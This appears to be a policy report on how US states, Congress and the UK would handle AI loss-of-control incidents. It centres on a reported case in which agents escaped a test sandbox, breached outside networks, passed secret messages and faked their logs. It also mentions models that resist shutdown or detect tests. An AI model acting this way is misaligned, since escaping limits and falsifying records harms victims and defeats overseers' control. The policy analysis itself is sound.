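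In the summary of IR 8621, NIST lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" as future work, along with gathering evidence and sharing information about incidents. That would clarify the duties of the organisations that make and use AI, but still leave open which public body should investigate when an agent escapes.

### Whom a company has to tell

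The ninth practice in the October guidance is "Notify Government". *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarizes the guidance and lists this practice after coordinating with affected parties and before sharing information publicly. All ten practices are voluntary, so no company has to notify anyone under them. A voluntary guide also can't give the agency that hears of an incident the power to demand logs or inspect a training run, or a budget to do so.

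The agencies also have no common scale for the reports they may receive. They list "Incident Severity Scores" among their areas for future work and meanwhile advise each company to set its own criteria, so two companies could rate the same escape very differently. Until the companies share a scale, a count of control incidents will reflect their reporting habits more than their agents' behavior.

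Companies already share some information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of leading AI developers. According to FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), this information covers exploitable flaws in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. An agent that misbehaves without being instructed to does not fit well into any of these categories. The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. It also warned the workshop against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. That warning is fair in the United States, where the FBI received the first report of an accident in a laboratory.

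One federal duty may already cover some control incidents. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* explains that civilian executive-branch agencies must notify CISA of security incidents involving their information and systems, including systems that contractors run. The law behind this duty uses the same two-part definition of an incident that the October guidance quotes. If a department's own AI agent broke the department's security policies, the department would probably have to notify CISA. A company testing an unreleased model on its own servers has no such duty.

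A much larger reporting scheme is close to completion. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but its requirements don't apply until CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed a legal deadline for the rule in October 2025 and a further target in May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US*). It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, 2026, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House, with deadlines set*). The rule was still there on 10 November, by which time CISA had added detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its reporting form (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

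Organisations under the rule will have 72 hours to report what SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes as "substantial cyber incidents". The draft covers organisations in 16 sectors that are too big to count as small businesses, and some others, such as hospitals, whatever their size. Poireault quotes an estimate of about 316,000 organisations in total. CISA will be able to subpoena those that don't comply. The draft also requires covered organisations to keep logs and other records of an incident for two years, which would help anyone trying to work out later whether the intruder was a criminal or an AI agent that nobody had told to break in.

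The rule would probably require victims to report some control incidents. If an agent escaped from a test and seriously damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report it, most likely as an attack by an unknown party. The developer whose agent caused the damage would probably have to report only if it belonged to a covered sector and its own systems were substantially harmed. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own network in July, so a similar case might qualify, but because of the damage to the developer's network rather than what the agents did elsewhere.

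The rule would almost certainly not cover the purchasing agent. The agent does not break into anything and uses an account it is allowed to use, so the hospital would have no substantial cyber incident to report, however much money it lost.

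## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: who must be told

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a compulsory reporting law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It lists loss of control among the dangers, names an office to receive reports, and allows fines for large companies that fail to report. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws together apply to effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because each covers any developer whose models people in the state can use.

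### What SB 53 counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) begins with a finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". The bill lists the risks it covers in two definitions, one of which depends on the other.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition covers only three kinds of conduct by the model. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which is defined separately in four clauses.

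| Clause | Does it need a human wrongdoer? | What harm does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | In practice, yes | A risk of harm above the threshold |
| Catastrophic risk: a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision | No | A risk of harm above the threshold |
| Catastrophic risk: evading the control of the developer or user | No | A risk of harm above the threshold |
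| Incident: unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of model weights | Usually a thief, but the wording also fits a model that copies itself | Death or bodily injury |
| Incident: harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Only for weapons | Harm from the catastrophe itself |
| Incident: loss of control of a frontier model | No | Death or bodily injury |
| Incident: a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No | None, but the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

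The clause on unsupervised crime covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Paul Ohm later suggested much the same comparison to senators. It avoids the problem of intent that makes the federal hacking statute so hard to apply. The clause also covers unsupervised cyberattacks, whether or not they would be crimes if a human had committed them.

The deception clause is the only one that can require a report before anybody is harmed. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", since otherwise a company would have to report every test that elicited deception. It also covers only deception of the developer. If the hospital's purchasing agent lied to staff about dropping a supplier, the agent's developer would not have to report it under this clause.

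The legislature did not define loss of control. This may matter less than the injury requirement, because a company whose model escapes without injuring anybody doesn't have to decide whether it lost control.

### The July intrusion, clause by clause

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It covers development and internal use as well as release, which makes it broader than Trump's early-access scheme of June 2026. Assuming that OpenAI's models passed the threshold, the law therefore covers all of them, including the unreleased research model.

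Three of the four incident clauses clearly don't apply. The agents copied Hugging Face's private code, not the weights of a frontier model. They carried out a cyberattack without supervision and arguably evaded OpenAI's control, but nothing in the published accounts suggests the harm reached that clause's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody died or was injured, so the clause on loss of control doesn't apply either.

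The deception clause is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR's investigation found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique, and if the logs misled OpenAI's staff or its automated grader, the agents subverted their developer's monitoring.

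The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", but the law's text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. METR interprets the exception in the same narrow way in its guide to AI regulation.

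The remaining question is whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents that attack a company together and falsify their records could plausibly do far more damage next time. But these agents were looking for test answers, and Hugging Face stopped them within days.

State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but the deception clause applies whether or not an event is a cybersecurity incident. The hearing took place about two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their findings, so the office may not have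 known about the faked logs. Its conclusion is defensible, but the law's text doesn't make it certain.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told Cal OES anyway. KQED reported that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a report could exist without the public knowing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

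A clear duty to report would have changed little in July, because developers have 15 days from discovering an incident and OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after it connected its agents to the break-in. Such a duty could have made more difference in late May, when an OpenAI team saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity. If SB 53 had covered escapes that hurt nobody, and if the team had recognised what it was seeing, a report would have been due around the middle of June, about four weeks before the intrusion.

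### Attempts to change the definition

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported on 24 August that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company once opposed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

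When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires an annual review of some of its definitions. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that would need to change to cover new threats.

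Newsom addressed that definition separately in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law. One change would add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that large developers had recently reported, which suggests that the existing definition did not cover them.

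On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). On 7 December state senators introduced bills on human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, along with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control as an incident, even if it caused no harm, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

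### Who reads the reports in California

Cal OES coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Developers and members of the public submit SB 53 reports through a portal on the page of its cybersecurity centre, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In August the California Governor's Office (2026) listed an expanded role for the centre as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence.

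The law gives loss of control its own clause, but the reports go to an office that specialises in attacks. Such an office can quickly warn other organisations about a software flaw an agent has exploited. It is less likely to know why the agent was looking for flaws, or which part of the agent's training to ask about.

A report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. SB 53 does not let it demand logs, inspect a training run or order a company to stop one. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which could be the police instead of Cal OES.

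Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

Two other parts of the law may cover the July events better than the incident clauses do:

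- **Internal use.** Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state can therefore hear about a risky unreleased model before any incident, but only what its developer has found and chosen to summarise.
- **Safety frameworks.** Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, so a company could break the law by ignoring its own rules even if nothing reportable happened.

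In February 2026, the Midas Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of violating its duty to follow its framework by releasing a model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required (Fortune, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation of the July hack. SB 53 would allow a penalty if Bonta shows that OpenAI broke its framework or made misleading statements about it.

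SB 53 includes no money for reading reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's implementation, called on California to ensure that companies give the government enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has studied the subject closely.

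Cal OES does not have to publish anything about incidents until 2027, when it starts publishing an annual summary without company names. If the summary shows no incidents, readers will find it hard to tell whether the models were safe, the definition of an incident was too narrow or companies failed to report.

### New York's financial regulator and Illinois's emergency agency

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. That summer, Illinois passed SB 315, named the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*.

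All three states define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Each definition includes an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading control, and each requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The July intrusion would not have met that threshold in New York or Illinois either. The states differ more in how soon companies must report and who receives the report.

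New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. California allows 15 days, but the starting point may matter more than the length of the deadline. OpenAI had an alert about its test on 27 June and did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July. A company that is slow to understand its own logs could report several weeks after the first warning and still meet a 72-hour deadline.

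New York's reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will register developers, charge them fees to fund its work, issue regulations and publish annual reports. Financial supervisors are used to watching the same firms for years and asking for more detail when a firm's answers are inadequate, which suits a risk that builds up over several training runs. But they have little reason to know how a model learns to cheat, so much will depend on whom the office hires. The office could adapt details of the scheme through regulations as AI agents change, whereas Cal OES can make rules under SB 53 only to recognise equivalent federal requirements.

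New York's final limits on penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

Like California, Illinois requires developers to report incidents to an emergency body, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. But they must also report to the attorney general, within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The attorney general, who can take a company to court, will therefore hear of an incident directly from the developer.

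Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The auditors could find a problem that a company has missed or would prefer not to report. However, developers keep the full audit and send the state a redacted copy, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Officials may therefore not see the most sensitive findings when they decide whether to investigate.

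Carahsoft believes the Illinois agency has to build a new regulatory function for all this, though the company sells technology to governments and so has a financial interest in the matter. The first Illinois report on incidents is due on 1 January 2029, two years after the law takes effect.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could pre-empt, or override, all three laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body.

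Federal attempts to block state AI laws began before Newsom signed California's. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a state had exceeded its powers.

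Mission Local noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told the site that federal regulation would be better and called for an institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blamed for the intrusion. But Governor Newsom declared in his September order that California would act because federal action was "not forthcoming".

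SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated standard satisfies the state's reporting duty, even if it reports only to the federal government. If it fails to meet that standard, it breaks California law.

In principle, this could make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that opt in. The October 2026 guidance is an unlikely candidate, because it leaves each company to set its own criteria for severity. Companies would also have little reason to choose it, since its definition of a control incident is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident.

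### The five questions

| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Separate clauses for loss of control and deception | Evading control is one form of catastrophic risk | Evading control is one form of catastrophic risk |
| Responsible body | Cal OES receives reports; the attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general |
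| Money | No sum for reviewing reports | Fees from developers | A new function for the agency to build |
| Measurement | Companies' own risk assessments | Companies' safety plans | Companies' risk assessments, with independent audits from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 in urgent cases |

California's SB 53 is strong evidence that a list can name loss of control, and give a public body duties over it, yet still miss a serious case. The law covers the same three dangers as Biden's 2023 order, but it makes one office responsible for receiving reports on all of them. On the state's reading, the July intrusion did not have to be reported because it had not done enough harm. Removing the injury requirement from the clause on loss of control would probably have changed that, but moving accidents to another category would not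 have.

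## Bills in Congress that would name a federal owner

State officials concluded that California's law did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and no federal law clearly required one either. Members of Congress have proposed making various federal bodies responsible for such cases. Under their bills, the Energy Department would test models, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could shut them down, a new office in the Commerce Department would supervise developers, or an independent board would investigate what went wrong.

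None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and unpassed bills lapse with it, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced models. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025, ten months before the intrusion. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" has separate entries for loss of control and for "scheming behavior", which means deceiving the people in charge of the system. Other entries cover weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets.

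The senators define loss of control very broadly. A system only has to meet any one of seven conditions, including that it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that writes 600 words when its operator has set a limit of 500 meets the definition. Only the last condition mentions harm, so the department would have to decide which deviations matter.

The bill would create a much stronger power to obtain evidence than any federal agency has now. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to hand over code, training data, weights and training details on request. Investigators could use these records to study how OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the ban on release applies only to developers that don't take part in the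 tests, so a developer whose model did badly in them could still release it. The bill also does not require anyone to report incidents.

The list separates loss of control from misuse, but the bill's most specific testing instruction concerns attackers. The department would have to use red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors" and test with jailbreaks that match those it expects in the real world. It would also have to report to Congress on scheming and self-replication, but the bill leaves the testing method for those to the department.

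The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill authorises no money. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly under a new agency. The department might therefore be responsible for the risk only until Congress gave that responsibility to another body.

The bill tracker LegisLetter's June 2026 entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, shows no action after the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. After the intrusion, Blumenthal cited the bill in a letter to OpenAI, reproduced by Capitol Releases, as an example of "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing". The bill's text is weaker than his description, since the department would arrange independent assessments only "to the extent feasible".

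### The testing centre and a new office at Commerce

A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write NIST's existing testing centre into law and fund it at $20 million a year, according to Transformer. The House Science Committee marked it up in late June. Some lawmakers wanted more money, but a House rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that $20 million is too little even for a "limited" centre and that $100 million would cover all the tasks in the AI Action Plan.

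A statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the centre and easier for the centre to recruit staff. The bill largely preserves the centre's current work, including voluntary agreements with companies, so it would not add much authority. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

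Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced part of it as a separate bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license private verifiers.

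Its definitions closely follow California's, but a loss of control or a theft of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. That period could start before the developer reached a final conclusion, so OpenAI might have had to report before July. But the definitions do not explain what loss of control means, so OpenAI's staff would still have had to decide whether agents that reached the internet in May had escaped control.

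The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to their systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report to them at least every six months. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could defend a dangerous model by showing that it was very useful. The Attorney General could seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million a day for breaches of the reporting rules. Developers' fees would pay for the register of companies.

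### A shutdown power for Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* described the bill as a response to the intrusion, but its text is dated 13 July, before its drafters could have known the cause. A critical article in Lawfare described Washington as more interested in reviving AI legislation than in how or why the intrusion happened.

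The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four "covered incidents":

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a model;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

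This is nearly the reverse of a list of security threats. A person could cause the first kind of incident, but the other three involve unintended failure or misalignment. Weapons and cybersecurity appear only among the factors for deciding which companies to cover. The hospital's purchasing agent, which fell outside Trump's June order, would probably qualify because it pursued a goal the hospital did not intend. Its model would need to have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and the company would need at least $500 million in annual revenue from such technology.

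It is harder to say whether the definition covers the Hugging Face intrusion, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. DHS could argue that the test legally ended when the agents left the sandbox, since the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown order would have good reason to argue that the exclusion still applied. California's narrower exception, for tests designed to elicit deception, would avoid most of this problem.

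DHS could order the company to restrict or shut down the model after finding that a covered incident had occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity data. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS could subpoena documents and witnesses and inspect sites. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. Companies would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

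DHS could issue the order only after an incident. If a laboratory test showed that a model would resist being switched off, DHS could not issue the order until the model resisted in ordinary use.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise these powers through the director of CISA, because the bill amends the part of the law that governs that agency. CISA still had hundreds of vacancies in September, and Lieu and Moran's bill authorises no new money. CISA's staff would have to judge whether a model had pursued an unintended goal, which is a question about training as much as about network security.

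Supporters argue somebody outside the company must be able to stop a dangerous system. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Nextgov/FCW that no advanced model should be in use without "a reliable off switch". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said the government should not depend on companies to decide when to pause or disable a model.

The term "kill switch" is diplomatically awkward. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just told US diplomats to push back against talk of an American technology "kill switch". Foreign customers had lost access to some models under White House restrictions, and might reasonably worry about a law that made shutdowns easier. In August, Lieu still wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to his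 office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

### An investigator that assigns no blame

On 8 September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in the Guardian for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. They wrote that no agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to examine the intrusion and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had studied it had done so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the article at length.

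Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can subpoena evidence, interview employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. For AI, the equivalent evidence would include model weights, training records and agent logs. Because the NTSB does not regulate airlines, it can criticise the regulator as freely as the operator.

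Arnold and Llerena would also protect developers. An investigation would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency could take priority over others. Giving one agency priority would have helped in summer 2026, when state attorneys general and several members of Congress were all asking OpenAI for records. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, called more broadly for the government to evaluate systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation.

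Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the bill that comes closest to naming a federal owner on 24 September. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), it would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party. The board would have engineers and forensic experts and could subpoena witnesses, but it would not assign legal fault or liability. Companies may speak more openly to a board that isn't trying to punish them, though it would still need subpoenas for those that don't.

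Markey's board would study hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses and gaps in federal oversight. Hugging Face is not a federal system, so the board might need to treat it as part of the information technology sector, which the government counts as critical infrastructure. The purchasing agent would be outside the board's main remit because it does not hack anyone.

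An investigator also has to hear about an incident before it can investigate. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered what their models had done. This is a slight overstatement, since Hugging Face had already found and reported the intrusion, but nobody outside OpenAI had identified its source. In June, according to Johnson, OpenAI's agents also breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and the Australian prime minister said the company told his government only on 10 September, through a general email inbox.

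Other bills would help with detection. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require developers to report safety incidents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, the Stop Rogue AI Act is meant to help businesses and federal agencies notice and stop dangerous agents in their own networks. Detection tools might have alerted the two organisations that hadn't noticed Anthropic's models.

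Before the intrusion, President Biden had called for boards modelled on the NTSB to review major cyber incidents, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reported. But a president can disband a board created by executive order. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a statutory Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would set it up, and its members would include people chosen by NIST and CISA.

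*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a further proposal on 18 November, during a series of technology outages. Outages often have no attacker, so a board that reviewed them would need to be good at investigating accidents.

### Choosing between the bodies

| Bill | Responsible body | Description of the danger | Who could compel evidence | Who could order action |
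|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Loss of control and scheming, separate from weaponisation | Energy Secretary | Nobody could stop a model for failing its tests |
| FRONTIER Act | New Under Secretary at Commerce | Loss of control and deception, separate from weapons | Licensed verifiers, at the largest developers | Courts, at the Attorney General's request |
| Kill Switch Act | DHS, through CISA | Unintended harm, concealment and loss of control | DHS | DHS, after an incident |
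| Markey's bill | Independent board | Hacks by AI agents | The board | Nobody |

A security department is the best choice if speed matters most. CISA already warns companies about attacks, and an agent spreading through other people's networks has to be stopped before anyone understands its training. But the department could regard the case as finished once the agent is offline.

Scientists at the Energy Department or the testing centre are better placed to find out why a model behaves as it does, preferably before its release. But they would see mainly what shows up in tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An independent investigator is best suited to take responsibility after an accident, because it has no earlier decision to defend. But it would start work too late to prevent the first accident, and companies could ignore its advice unless a regulator acted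 on it.

Congress could combine these roles, as it has in aviation. Each role would need funding, but the Energy and DHS bills authorise none. The three bills in the table that define AI incidents in detail have sponsors from both parties and already separate loss of control from misuse, so defining the category is no longer the main obstacle.

### The argument for using existing laws

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley proposed a simpler principle than any of these schemes: "if you break it, you pay for it". He has also suggested changing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. The senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI down would let China take the lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After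 OpenAI Hack*).

Other Republicans doubt that Congress needs new rules. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know first where "existing laws are inadequate", and named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws on fraud and theft as examples of existing laws. He also warned that a regulation could take two or three years to write, by which time the technology would have changed. Johnson (2026) notes in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking law, poses a problem because it requires intent.

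Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, made a better version of the argument. Chilson told the committee that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law can hold them responsible if they did so without reasonable care. Chilson also urged the Federal Trade Commission to pursue deceptive practices more aggressively. This approach avoids the problem of intent.

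Stricter enforcement would still require somebody to establish what the staff knew and which precautions they skipped, much the same evidence that an independent investigator would collect. In the July intrusion, those facts were in OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI decided how much of the logs outsiders could examine. Burlison's worry about delay also applies less to a power to demand records than to detailed technical standards, because that power remains useful when models change.

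Democrats at the December hearing promised investigations and new rules starting in January. Morgan Plummer, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to require companies to test for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, report serious incidents and give independent evaluators access. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan outline from November, would make companies publish and enforce safety frameworks and disclose how they use AI for research and development.

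In September, OpenAI too urged members of Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were then negotiating a bipartisan bill. People involved saw it as the only realistic chance of passing a law before the midterm elections, but the elections passed without one.

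## The UK National Risk Register: malicious, non-malicious and chronic risks

The United Kingdom has a general method for deciding who handles a national emergency. Officials list the most serious risks, score them, write a scenario for each and name a lead department. They do this for accidents as well as attacks, so they could assign a department to handle a loss of control over AI even if nobody intended harm. But the government classes AI as a chronic risk, a slow and lasting problem, and assesses chronic risks differently.

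### How a risk gets a department

The National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The newest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July, the day after Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents and a week before the public learned whose they were. It covers 95 risks, all with a national impact, so it would not include the hospital's purchasing agent.

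For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill. Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and panels from industry, academia, charities and local bodies challenge the results. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which the UK government published with the register, this pandemic scores 5 for impact (catastrophic) and 4 for likelihood (a 5–25% chance).

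The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, designates a lead department for each type of emergency, usually the one that already makes policy on the subject. The government's August 2023 list, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, gives the lead department six jobs, from spotting the risk to organising recovery. They include writing emergency plans and testing them in exercises. The department's top civil servant answers to the minister for this work, and the minister answers to Parliament.

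The UK government said in its 2025 resilience plan that each risk in the NSRA has a lead department for planning, so adding a risk to the assessment gives a department a duty to plan for it. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes how departments and local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and councils, use the assessment's scenarios to write response plans and build up equipment and staff.

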